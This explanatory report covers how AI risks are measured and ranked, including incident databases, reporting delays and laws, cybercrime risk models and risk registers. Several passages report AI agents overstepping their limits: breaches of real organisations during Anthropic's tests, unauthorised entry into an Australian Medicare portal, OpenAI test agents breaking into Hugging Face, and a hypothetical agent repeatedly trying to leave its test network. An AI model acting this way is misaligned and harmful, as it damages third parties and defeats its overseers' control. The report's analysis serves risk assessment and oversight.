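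| Latest count | Numbered up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026 | About 19,533 at the start of December 2026 | 1,600 |

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the database's first 750 or so incidents, and the database has roughly doubled in size since then. In *How is AI harming us?*, the source of the figure for the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that the trends in its data are only indicative. The tracker reuses the AI Incident Database's records, so finding the same trend in both does not independently confirm it.

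The OECD's total is about twelve times as high, partly because it includes hazards. The entries for 1 December on *AIM*, the OECD monitor's public page, include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could make asset prices collapse and a credit agency's test of how AI might affect companies' ratings. Neither describes harm that has happened. One entry labelled as an incident combines AISI's test of GPT-6 models on a simulated network with a real attack on Canadian government services. Another entry for that day seems to describe the same attack. The total therefore includes a laboratory test as real harm and probably includes the Canadian attack twice.

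The monitor's method causes some double counting. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. A case that returns to the news when it reaches court may therefore be counted again. The same page gives the monitor's average as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The OECD listed about 14,557 entries in late April 2026, and the total has since grown by about 23 a day.

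In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined records from the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and a third collection called AIAAIC, kept those in which harm had occurred, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor, far fewer than its headline total. For counting harm, 9,001 is a better starting point than 19,533, though it still includes only incidents that became public.

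### How attention changes the numbers

An incident database can list many incidents from one place because an editor took an interest in it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. At least 15 of them, about one in ten, concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-made videos around an election there and worked back through the local press. Kosovo probably doesn't suffer a tenth of the world's AI harm. The cluster suggests that similar searches might find many more incidents in other countries whose news rarely reaches the English-language press.

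Journalists' interests change too. In the AI Incident Database's analysis of its own reports, coverage of self-driving cars kept growing after 2018, while coverage of robot incidents fell sharply. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. A fake video of a president is easy to notice and makes a good story, so this share is a poor measure of how much of AI's total harm comes from fakes.

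More attention to AI probably increases the number of reports, but familiarity may reduce it, since a newspaper that covered the first voice-cloning scam won't cover the thousandth. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, suggests that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of extra attention. If so, scams could rise steeply while the number of reports stays flat.

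One way to correct for media attention is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk on the OECD's data, reports that this share has stayed stable while the number of incidents has risen. According to the monitor's page, the share has gone down. Either result is some evidence that media attention explains part of the rise, but not that AI is getting safer per use. If companies launch twice as many products and newspapers cover every launch, incidents will fall as a share of AI news even if each product is as dangerous as before.

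In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose comparing harm with exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm to occur. If harm doubles while exposure triples, harm per exposure falls by a third. They would call this trend "mitigating", because safeguards may be working even though more people are getting hurt. If exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, they call the trend "escalating" and recommend an urgent response. They don't classify the trend when the plausible range for either quantity covers more than a factor of 100.

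Their main example is conversations in which American users talk to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and it encourages them or fails to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the 2024 records described two cases of harm, while the 2025 records described between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of them summarised whole groups of cases. One of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The rise is therefore sixfold if an analyst counts records, and more than 5,000-fold if the analyst counts cases. Most of the larger figure probably reflects a change in what OpenAI made public, not in how its chatbot behaved.

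### Estimating what nobody reported

Under-reporting matters more for priorities when it affects some risks more than others. Suppose a database has 300 reports for risk A and 50 for risk B, so A looks six times as common. If 60% of A's events lead to a report, the true total is 300 / 0.60 = 500. If only 5% of B's events do, the true total is 50 / 0.05 = 1,000, which makes B twice as common as A.

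Incident reports may capture crashes involving self-driving cars, which happen in public and involve the police, more often than emotional dependence on chatbots. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that harms which build up slowly rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. It also found no first-hand accounts from children, because a journalist, lawyer, regulator or company had described every incident.

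The corrected totals are only as accurate as the reporting shares used, and nobody has measured those shares for most AI risks. If B's share were 10% instead of 5%, the two risks would tie. If it were 15%, B's total would be 333 and A would be ahead. A survey that asked a random sample of people whether they had suffered each harm, and whether they had told anyone, could often show whether B's share is above or below 10%. It would cost little compared with funding the wrong programme.

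Analysts can also estimate the total from two incomplete lists, in the same way that a company can estimate its number of abusive accounts. Suppose one database has 120 incidents of some kind, another has 80, and 24 appear in both. The first database contains 30% of the second's incidents, so the estimated total is:

120 / 0.30 = 120 × 80 / 24 = 400

The two databases together contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents, so about 224 of the estimated 400 are missing from both. Allowing for chance alone, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 280 to 500.

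A much larger error arises if the lists aren't independent, and incident databases rarely are, because they mostly draw on the same English-language news. Suppose 4,000 incidents happened and 400 of them reached the English-language press. If one database found 30% of those 400 and the other found 20%, they would have 120 and 80 entries, with 24 in common. The estimate would again be 400, which is the number of incidents that reached that press but only a tenth of the number that happened.

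Errors in matching push the estimate the other way. If the databases share 48 incidents but the analyst fails to match half of them because the descriptions differ so much, the estimate doubles from 200 to 400. The MIT tracker copies its incidents from the first list, so if an analyst used it as the second, nearly every entry would match and hardly any incidents would seem to be missing. A second list from a source other than the news, such as hospital records, insurance claims or complaints to banks, would be much more informative.

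### How long the 2026 agent incidents took to surface

Several incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, and their dates give a rough measure of how far public knowledge lags behind events.

| What happened | When | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | 10 September, in a report to the Australian government | 84 days |
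| Breaches of real organisations during Anthropic's tests | From April | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed them | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Cases involving Google's Gemini | May | Confirmed in September | 93–152 days |

Some dates are given as ranges because only the month is known. Someone ranking risks on 31 August would have known about the Anthropic breaches, which affected three organisations according to the news agency Anadolu, but would have had no report of the Medicare access and no confirmation of the Gemini cases. The most recent months on a chart of incidents therefore tend to look safer than they were. If only half of a quarter's incidents were public when counted, an analyst would need to double the figure before comparing it with earlier quarters.

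Even these delays probably understate the problem. They exclude incidents that never come to light, and a table compiled in the year the incidents happened also omits any that take two years to surface.

The dates also don't show whether a company took months to notice an incident or noticed at once and took months to tell anyone. A legal deadline can shorten the delay in reporting, but a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and noticing sooner requires better records of what agents do and people or software to check them.

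Databases then add their own delay. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for cases of AI systems deceiving people or evading their control, notes that a report can take days to months to enter a database. Atherton held several agent incidents from late July for the next roundup because editors processed them after the cut-off. The incidents that did go in included a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021, almost five years earlier. Allmendinger and colleagues could find a start date for only 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents they compared with company filings. For the other 865, they had to use the date under which a database listed them, so nobody can calculate the full delay.

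### What should these events change?

Anthropic's artificial tests led to breaches of real organisations, which shows that AI systems can do unauthorised damage outside simulations. Funders should treat such intrusions as a harm that already happens, and estimate their frequency and cost as they would for fraud.

It is less clear how much these events should raise estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI systems will escape human control with catastrophic results at 2%. They think incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if the world is heading for that outcome, and a 60% chance if developers keep the problem under control. After the incidents, their estimate should be (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6), or about 3%. The change is small because careless set-up and over-eager agents would produce such incidents in either world.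 If they had given the incidents only a 10% chance in the safer world, their estimate should rise to about 16%. People should therefore consider how likely an incident would have been in the safer world, as well as how alarming it is.

The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected to be similarly cautious. They predicted that their median estimate of existential risk would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point even if developers tried to disable an AI system because it had sought power. An agent entering a system without permission is weaker evidence of this risk, since it may have misunderstood the limits of its task.

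The events are weak evidence of which company is most dangerous. Anthropic's breaches are on the list because Anthropic disclosed them. A rival with no known breaches may have safer agents, or may not have searched its records. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a sound measure of exposure. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tests they ran. Punishing the company with the most disclosed breaches would also discourage companies from looking for them, as with counts of misuse.

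A dramatic year for agents also shouldn't lower the priority of other risks. Power centralisation and the erosion of shared facts don't usually produce an event with a date and a victim, so incident reports can easily miss them. In the roundup for May to July, scams and impersonation accounted for 27 of the 148 new incidents, political influence operations for 25, and agents, cybersecurity and related misuse for 11. Employment, pricing and profiling together accounted for only five. A funder who divided money in these proportions would spend more than five times as much on scams and impersonation as on employment, pricing and profiling combined, mainly because a scam makes a better news story than a job that is never advertised.

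Anthropic's breaches suggest that testing needs to be made safer, as does AISI's decision in August to pause its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people. A funder who relied on the incident databases would see little need for this, because MIT's classification puts no more than a few percent of each year's incidents before deployment. Isolating test networks from the internet would remove much of this testing risk and probably costs little compared with most programmes, which makes it a good investment even for a funder whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe hasn't changed.

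### Who has to report, and how fast?

AI companies often learn about an incident before anyone else does, but they are rarely the first to make it public. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies report fewer than 2% of incidents. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, gives a plausible reason in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*: an honest internal account of what went wrong is what a victim's lawyer would want to find, so the companies that best understand a failure have the most to lose by writing it down.

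Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about important risks, including those from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether these filings mentioned the type of risk behind each of the 1,901 incidents. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. One would expect this gap because the rules were written for investors, who lose money when a product fails but not necessarily when society is harmed. Filings are therefore a poor substitute for incident reports about risks that fall mainly on the public.

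Three laws require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to a government.

| | European Union, AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
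| What | Serious incidents | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| To whom | The EU AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state government |
| Published results | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised yearly summary due from 2027 | None yet |

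No regulator appears to have published any results under these laws, so the laws haven't yet improved anyone's estimate of a risk. California's first summary could begin to change that, but if it leaves out too much detail, readers may not be able to tell which kind of system was involved.

Most AI systems fall outside these duties. Mengesha and colleagues say the American laws apply to only a handful of developers, and found no other place that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. The EU has a separate duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but The National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

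The thresholds could also exclude some of the year's agent incidents. Under California's law, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. So a company whose agent entered a government portal without hurting anyone might not have to report the incident, unless it met another part of the definition. The deadlines are much shorter than the 84 days in the Medicare case, but they generally start when a developer learns of an incident. Independent audits could help by checking whether a company looks for incidents.

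### Learning from near misses

Aviation authorities investigate every serious accident and also collect reports of near-accidents. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send a confidential report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator and removes names before it shares a report. Someone who broke a rule by mistake and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. McGregor argues that people report their failures because of this blameless approach.

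Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. Suppose an industry has about 400 near misses and four accidents a year, and a new safeguard halves the risk of both. A fall to about 200 near misses would be far too large to be chance, but a fall to two accidents could easily be luck. This works only if people keep reporting the same share of near misses. In a voluntary aviation scheme, a rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have come to trust the scheme, so the reports are better for finding causes than for measuring rates.

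An AI scheme would need a wider definition of a near miss than the AI Incident Database uses. Atherton and McGregor count an event if someone outside the system prevents the harm, such as a worker who cuts the power to a dangerous robot. They usually exclude events in which the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. This is sensible for a public record of harm, but engineers would want to know about both. If an agent tries to leave its test network 50 times and the last of three barriers stops it each time, nobody is harmed, but the developer learns that the first two barriers don't work.

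Reports would also need more detail than newspapers can supply. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that public databases lack the records needed to find causes, including logs of what the agent did and details of the system and its tools. Companies have these records but won't share them freely with people who could sue them. A body that keeps records confidential could receive them and publish only the lessons.

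Copying aviation's protection from penalties would be harder, because a pilot who reports a mistake risks a personal penalty, while an AI company risks lawsuits from people it has harmed. Shielding the company from those lawsuits would deny victims compensation so that others could learn from the incident. A fairer rule would stop lawyers from using the confidential report but let victims sue on any other evidence. Individual engineers should also be able to report without their employer's permission, because a company may decide it is safer to stay silent.

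Companies with the most to hide would not report to a purely voluntary scheme. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed requiring reports of certain incidents and leaving reports of others voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares how such schemes can work, using nine case studies of safety-critical industries. McGregor would start with security incidents, because governments already collect reports of software flaws and companies object less to sharing them. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the relevant terms and begin with voluntary reporting.

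A reporting scheme that started with security would suit the agent incidents of 2026 well, but it would leave out emotional dependence, discrimination and most other harms that databases already under-count. Any scheme should also require companies to report how many agent sessions they ran in the same period, so that a regulator could calculate near misses per million sessions.

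## How can different kinds of evidence be combined into one comparison?

An incident report may show what one cyberattack cost, and a capability test may show how often a model takes over a simulated network. Neither is enough to work out how much harm AI adds to cybercrime in a year, which a funder would need to know before comparing cybercrime with other risks. A risk model breaks a risk pathway into steps, uses such evidence to give each step a number with a range, and combines the numbers to estimate the total harm.

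### A cybercrime model with four numbers

A very simple model of cybercrime needs only one line:

expected harm per year = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose that without AI, 200 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The groups make 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed, so the baseline harm is $200 million a year. Now suppose AI lets each group make ten attempts a year and raises the success rate to 3%. Of 2,000 attempts, 60 succeed, and the harm is $600 million. AI therefore adds $400 million a year in harm.

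Extra attempts alone would add $200 million in harm, and the higher success rate alone would add $100 million. Together they add $400 million, because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

All four numbers are uncertain. The table shows how much harm AI adds if one number varies over an invented range and the others stay the same.

| Number | Range | Harm that AI adds | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
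| Success rate with AI | 2% to 6% | $200 million to $1 billion | Capability tests and uplift trials |
| Attempts per group with AI | 8 to 12 | $280 million to $520 million | Monitoring by AI companies and security firms |
| Harm per success | $8 million to $12 million | $320 million to $480 million | Incident reports, insurance claims and surveys of victims |
| Number of groups | 180 to 220 | $360 million to $440 million | Police investigations and threat reports |

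The success rate causes by far the widest range, so researchers should try to measure it first, for example through trials. Britain's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers.

The harm per successful attack is hard to estimate because many victims never report an attack. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare these losses with an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The global estimate is about 30 times the FBI figure, partly because of under-reporting and partly because it covers many more countries and includes what organisations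 spend on defence.

The same calculation can compare programmes, which most surveys of experts don't attempt. A defence that lowered the new success rate from 3% to 2.5% would prevent $100 million of harm a year. A police operation that closed 20 of the 200 groups would prevent $60 million if nobody replaced them. If the two cost the same, the defence would be better value.

### What published risk models have found

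*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models built with these four factors. The research organisation SaferAI led the work. The models cover attacks from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model splits an attack's chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, which the team took from a standard list of 14 tactics that attackers use.

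The team first estimated the harm without AI, using published data and an expert's review of each model. To link these estimates to what AI can do, they then used two benchmarks, one with 40 hacking puzzles and one with 40 real software flaws. They asked, for example, how often a step would succeed if criminals had an AI system that could solve a particular puzzle. The answers are opinions, because nobody has data that connect a benchmark score to real attacks.

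Nine cybersecurity experts gave those opinions for one risk model, ransomware attacks on small firms, in a two-round version of the Delphi method. A risk model of this size needs about 50 estimates from each person, so for the other eight risk models the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented experts. A computer then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value from each range and multiplying the values together. Each time, it took all the values from the same expert, so that one person's pessimistic answers stayed together.

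Access to the best AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine models, most of all for amateur phishing, but lowered it for espionage by top states and ransomware attacks on large firms. The explanation in the simulated experts' responses was that AI tools might hinder such skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts sometimes gave ranges much narrower than the baseline's, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of very large losses. Part of the apparent fall may therefore be an error in the method.

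In the ransomware model for small firms, human and simulated experts' estimates of probabilities differed by 6% on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

Multiplying several good estimates can still produce a wide range. Suppose the 95% range for each of four numbers runs from half the best guess to double it. If the errors are independent, the 95% range for the product runs from about a quarter of the best guess to four times it. If all four numbers are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 16.

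Ratios are more reliable than totals because some errors cancel out. If the example had 400 criminal groups instead of 200, the harm would double both with and without AI, so AI would still triple the harm. Murray and colleagues report their results mainly as ratios. But a ratio can't show where money would do the most good, since tripling a loss of $1 million adds far less harm than raising a loss of $1 billion by 10%.

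Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, though they think the models can help set priorities. Comparisons between scenarios are reliable only if the simulated experts make similar errors in all of them, and the two odd results suggest that they don't. The results are also old, and the best AI in the models solved 55% of the puzzles and 12.5% of the tasks with real flaws. The team also modelled an AI system that solves every task on both benchmarks, and estimated much more harm. After the network takeovers of 2026, that version may be more realistic.

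A model of a single kind of attack can go into more detail. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied programs that spread by themselves and destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage. The hardest part of making one is finding a way to break into widely used software without any action by the user. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers do this within three months.

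They estimated the risk in two ways. First they combined attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the likely damage, and calculated that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm, with wide uncertainty intervals. They then asked people to estimate the overall risk directly, and those answers implied that AI would make it about three to five times as high. The second method is a useful check on the first, because a mistake in the model's structure wouldn't affect it. SaferAI's researchers say in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about their own models, that they aren't sure whether making detailed estimates adds more accuracy than multiplying them together loses. But the two results aren't independent. Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave of the survey, and all had received an earlier version of the report.

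Respondents agreed more about the size of the risk than about its causes. They disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable middling hackers already are, so research on these two questions could improve the model most. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti say both forecasts now look conservative, because Claude Mythos was so much better at attacking software than earlier models.

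Both studies assume that attackers can use AI without safeguards. If only half the groups in the cybercrime example could get such access, AI would add $200 million instead of $400 million. Anterola and colleagues account for access by multiplying the harm by a factor that depends on how a company releases its model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for access limited to trusted users, and possibly higher than 1 for open weights. Their values for cybercrime are illustrative guesses. When they tried the same method on biological attacks, they decided that there was too little evidence to support any number, and listed what was missing instead. Funders therefore can't yet compare a modelled figure for cybercrime with an equally good one for biological weapons, though many of them want that comparison most.

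### Where the multiplication goes wrong

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on the best way to model AI risk. This is awkward for AI companies in Europe, because the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Engineers have used similar methods for nuclear reactors since the 1970s, but they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, which nobody can do for a system that people use for almost everything.

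A model can therefore leave out the pathway that matters most. Murray and colleagues excluded attacks on critical infrastructure by amateurs, who generally can't carry them out today. If AI made such attacks possible, they would be hard to estimate with this method, because the baseline number of attempts is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. The total from a set of models estimates only the harm from the pathways they include, not the harm from all AI-enabled cybercrime.

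Another common mistake is to treat the steps of an attack as independent. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 25%. The true rate is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 41%, because most attackers who pass the first step are skilled. The analyst should estimate how often attackers who pass the first step also pass the second. Here the answer is 82%, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the correct 41%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), an earlier report by some of the same researchers, proposes Bayesian networks for this. These are diagrams that show which events affect the probability of others, and analysts can update them when a new test result or incident comes in.

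Attackers also adapt. If better defences halved the success rate in the example from 3% to 1.5%, the model would predict that harm falls from $600 million to $300 million. But if AI made attempts cheap and the groups made 20 a year instead of ten, the harm would return to $600 million. Defenders adapt too, but Murray and colleagues left this out because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. An analyst can at least rerun the model with a plausible response from each side and see whether the preferred programme still ranks first.

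Expected harm doesn't distinguish a steady loss from a small chance of disaster. A certain loss of $100 million a year and a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion have the same expected harm, but a government may care much more about avoiding the second. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount, though their own method doesn't estimate extreme losses separately.

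For slow social harms, there may be no attempts or successes to count. A researcher could estimate the harm from overreliance by multiplying the number of heavy users by the share who lose an important skill and by the harm that loss does to each of them, though people would dispute the last number. A unit of lost trust in shared facts is even harder to define. Jackson and colleagues limit their study to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control, and leave out job losses and algorithmic bias. As with capability tests, funders could overrate the risks that have a published model.

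### What can governments learn from a national risk register?

Governments had to compare unlike dangers long before AI, and some use a national risk register to do it. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is based on the government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country, and its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method. Officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each of 95 risks, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. They score each scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 to place the risk on a grid, and panels from industry, charities and universities challenge the results.

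| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |

The grid sorts risks into groups without ranking them in a single order. Officials score a pandemic from an unknown pathogen 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which places it among the most serious risks. But one risk with a likelihood score of 4 may be five times as likely as another with the same score.

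The scores also cover different periods, the next two years for attacks and the next five for accidents or natural hazards, because malicious threats change faster. If a cyberattack and a flood each had a 2% chance of happening every year, the cyberattack would score 3, for a chance of about 4% over two years, and the flood would score 4, for a chance of about 10% over five.

A risk's rating depends heavily on which scenario officials choose. They rate a cyberattack on a water company as "moderate", with up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. They rate a general failure of the water supply as "catastrophic", after further analysis led them to raise its impact. Both could leave people without water, so the ratings presumably differ because one scenario assumes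 a longer and more severe failure.

AI doesn't have its own square on the grid. The government treats it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and assesses such risks separately with a different method. Officials responsible for each emergency must also show how AI could make it worse. This is sensible, since AI can contribute to many emergencies, but the final score doesn't show how much of the risk comes from AI. The security minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in a written answer that the science ministry keeps another register for AI alone, which includes loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

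A policymaker can use the national register to decide which emergencies to prepare for, whatever their cause. Its grid is less useful for dividing an AI safety budget, because it doesn't show how much AI adds to each risk or how much a programme would reduce that risk.

### Two scientific reports that leave the choice to governments

Other bodies combine evidence in words. The independent experts who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had full discretion over its content, according to Bengio and colleagues, although 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The writers therefore judged how much weight to give each study. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian government's page on it, so governments are left to decide which risk should get money first.

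This kind of report is most useful as a source for the steps of a risk model. For example, its estimate of how many people use AI helps to show how many are exposed to a harm. Its description of missing data also helps analysts see which numbers nobody has measured, so they can give those numbers a wide range.

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). It has 40 members from around the world and published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its mandate is to record where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This lets 40 people publish together, but readers can't tell whether two members or fifteen objected to a finding.

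The panel selected "some of the most pressing" risks and arranged its findings by subject, without ranking them by severity or likelihood. The first risk in a chapter may therefore not be the worst, and a missing risk may still be serious. The report puts more emphasis than most risk models on who is harmed. It notes that AI-generated sexual abuse material mainly harms women and children, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. A government could use these findings to check whether its own estimates overlook particular groups.

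Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one and co-chairs the other, and both teams review much of the same research. Their updates are still useful, because a change in their conclusions could show a government that its own estimates are out of date. The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

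### Comparing deaths, money and unfair treatment

Neither panel offers a way to weigh a death against a lost job or an unfair decision. One option is to convert everything to a single scale. Murray and colleagues count only dollars, so if a cyberattack on a hospital killed patients, their model would include the financial cost but not the deaths. Saeri and colleagues rate deaths and financial losses on the same five-level scale. A single scale makes it easy to rank risks, but anyone who sees only the final score can't tell how much money counted as equal to a death.

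The British register instead scores a risk by its most severe consequences across seven kinds of impact, including human welfare, the economy and the environment. Officials don't need to add deaths to pounds, but they still have to decide how many deaths are as serious as a given financial loss. The rule also discards information about the less severe impacts. If the worst kind of impact alone sets the score, a disaster that scores 4 for the economy and 1 for everything else gets the same score as one that scores 4 on all seven.

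Showing the harms side by side keeps that information. The table gives invented estimates of the harm that AI adds each year in four areas.

| Risk | Money lost | Expected deaths | People wrongly refused benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | $400 million | 0 | 0 |
| Voice-cloning scams | $150 million | 0 | 0 |
| Engineered pandemics | $100 million | 60 | 0 |
| Biased benefit decisions | $50 million | 0 | 40,000 |

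A minister can see from this table what each risk involves, but still has to choose which to prioritise. The next step is to try different weights for the columns and see which rankings stay the same. Cyberattacks rank above scams whatever the weights, because they cost more money and are at least as bad in every other column. The minister can use that result without first settling any dispute about values.

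Whether cyberattacks or pandemics rank higher depends on the value of preventing a death. At $1 million per death, pandemics do $160 million of harm, less than half as much as cyberattacks. At $10 million, they do $700 million. The two are equal at $5 million. Biased decisions rank above cyberattacks if wrongly refusing someone benefits counts as more than $8,750 of harm. These break-even values give people specific questions to answer, such as whether preventing a death is worth more than $5 million. Someone who thinks that harm to poor people should count for more can give it a higher weight and see whether the order changes.

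The estimates of harm need the same check as the weights. Suppose three officials value preventing a death at $2 million, $5 million and $10 million, so that on the figures in the table they disagree about whether pandemics or cyberattacks come first. Suppose also that the estimate of 60 deaths is very uncertain, and the true figure could be 6 or 600. With 6 deaths and the same financial loss, pandemics would come first only for someone who valued preventing a death at more than $50 million, so all three officials would put cyberattacks first. With 600 deaths, the threshold would be $500,000, and all three would put pandemics first. A better estimate of the pandemic risk could therefore settle their disagreement about the budget, even though their values differ.

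## When should policymakers act before the evidence is clear?

Policymakers can use a better estimate of a risk to settle an argument about a budget, but the danger may arrive before the estimate is ready. This problem is called the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may pick the wrong risk or pass a law that does more harm than good, while those who wait may have no time left to act.

Sometimes the evidence arrives only after the harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't know until a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

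### The cost of waiting for a year

Suppose a government could spend 10 units on a programme that would prevent 100 units of harm if a danger is real, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that it is. Without the programme the expected harm is 30 units, so funding it is better than never acting. But a year of research would show whether the danger is real. If it isn't, the government will have saved 10 units by waiting.

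The cost of waiting depends on how likely a real danger is to strike during that year:

expected cost of waiting = 0.3 × (chance of a strike × 100 + 10)

The 10 in brackets is the price of the programme. The government will buy it at the end of the year if the danger is real, even if the danger has already caused harm once.

| Chance that a real danger strikes within the year | Cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting |
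|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6 |
| 20% | 10 | 9 |
| 30% | 10 | 12 |

The two options cost the same when the chance of a strike is about 23%. So the government needs to know both whether the danger is real and how soon it could strike.

These figures assume that the research is free and always right, and that the programme works completely, starts at once, does no harm of its own and costs the same next year. Other assumptions can reverse the answer. If nobody does the research, the government learns almost nothing by waiting. With a 10% chance of a strike, it would pay 10 units for the programme a year late, on top of 3 units in expected harm, which is worse than acting now. Faster research makes waiting more attractive. With a 30% chance of a strike each year, an answer after six months would cut the cost of waiting from 12 units to about 8.

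A cheap temporary measure can also make waiting safer. Suppose the government can spend 2 units to halve the chance of a strike during the year. If that chance is 30%, waiting now costs 2 + 0.3 × (15 + 10) = 9.5 units, slightly less than acting now. If the chance is only 10%, the measure costs more than it saves.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject calculations like these for AI. They repeat the common objection that such probabilities have no tested basis, and add that the costs are also uncertain and that a policy meant to reduce a risk may increase it.

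This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to know that the chance of a strike is 20% and not 30%, but a weaker one to working out the break-even point. If every plausible estimate is below 23%, the officials can wait without agreeing on a number. If the estimates run from 1% to 90%, the officials can't decide from the calculation and have to look for policies that do reasonably well across the whole range.

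### How much evidence should a law need?

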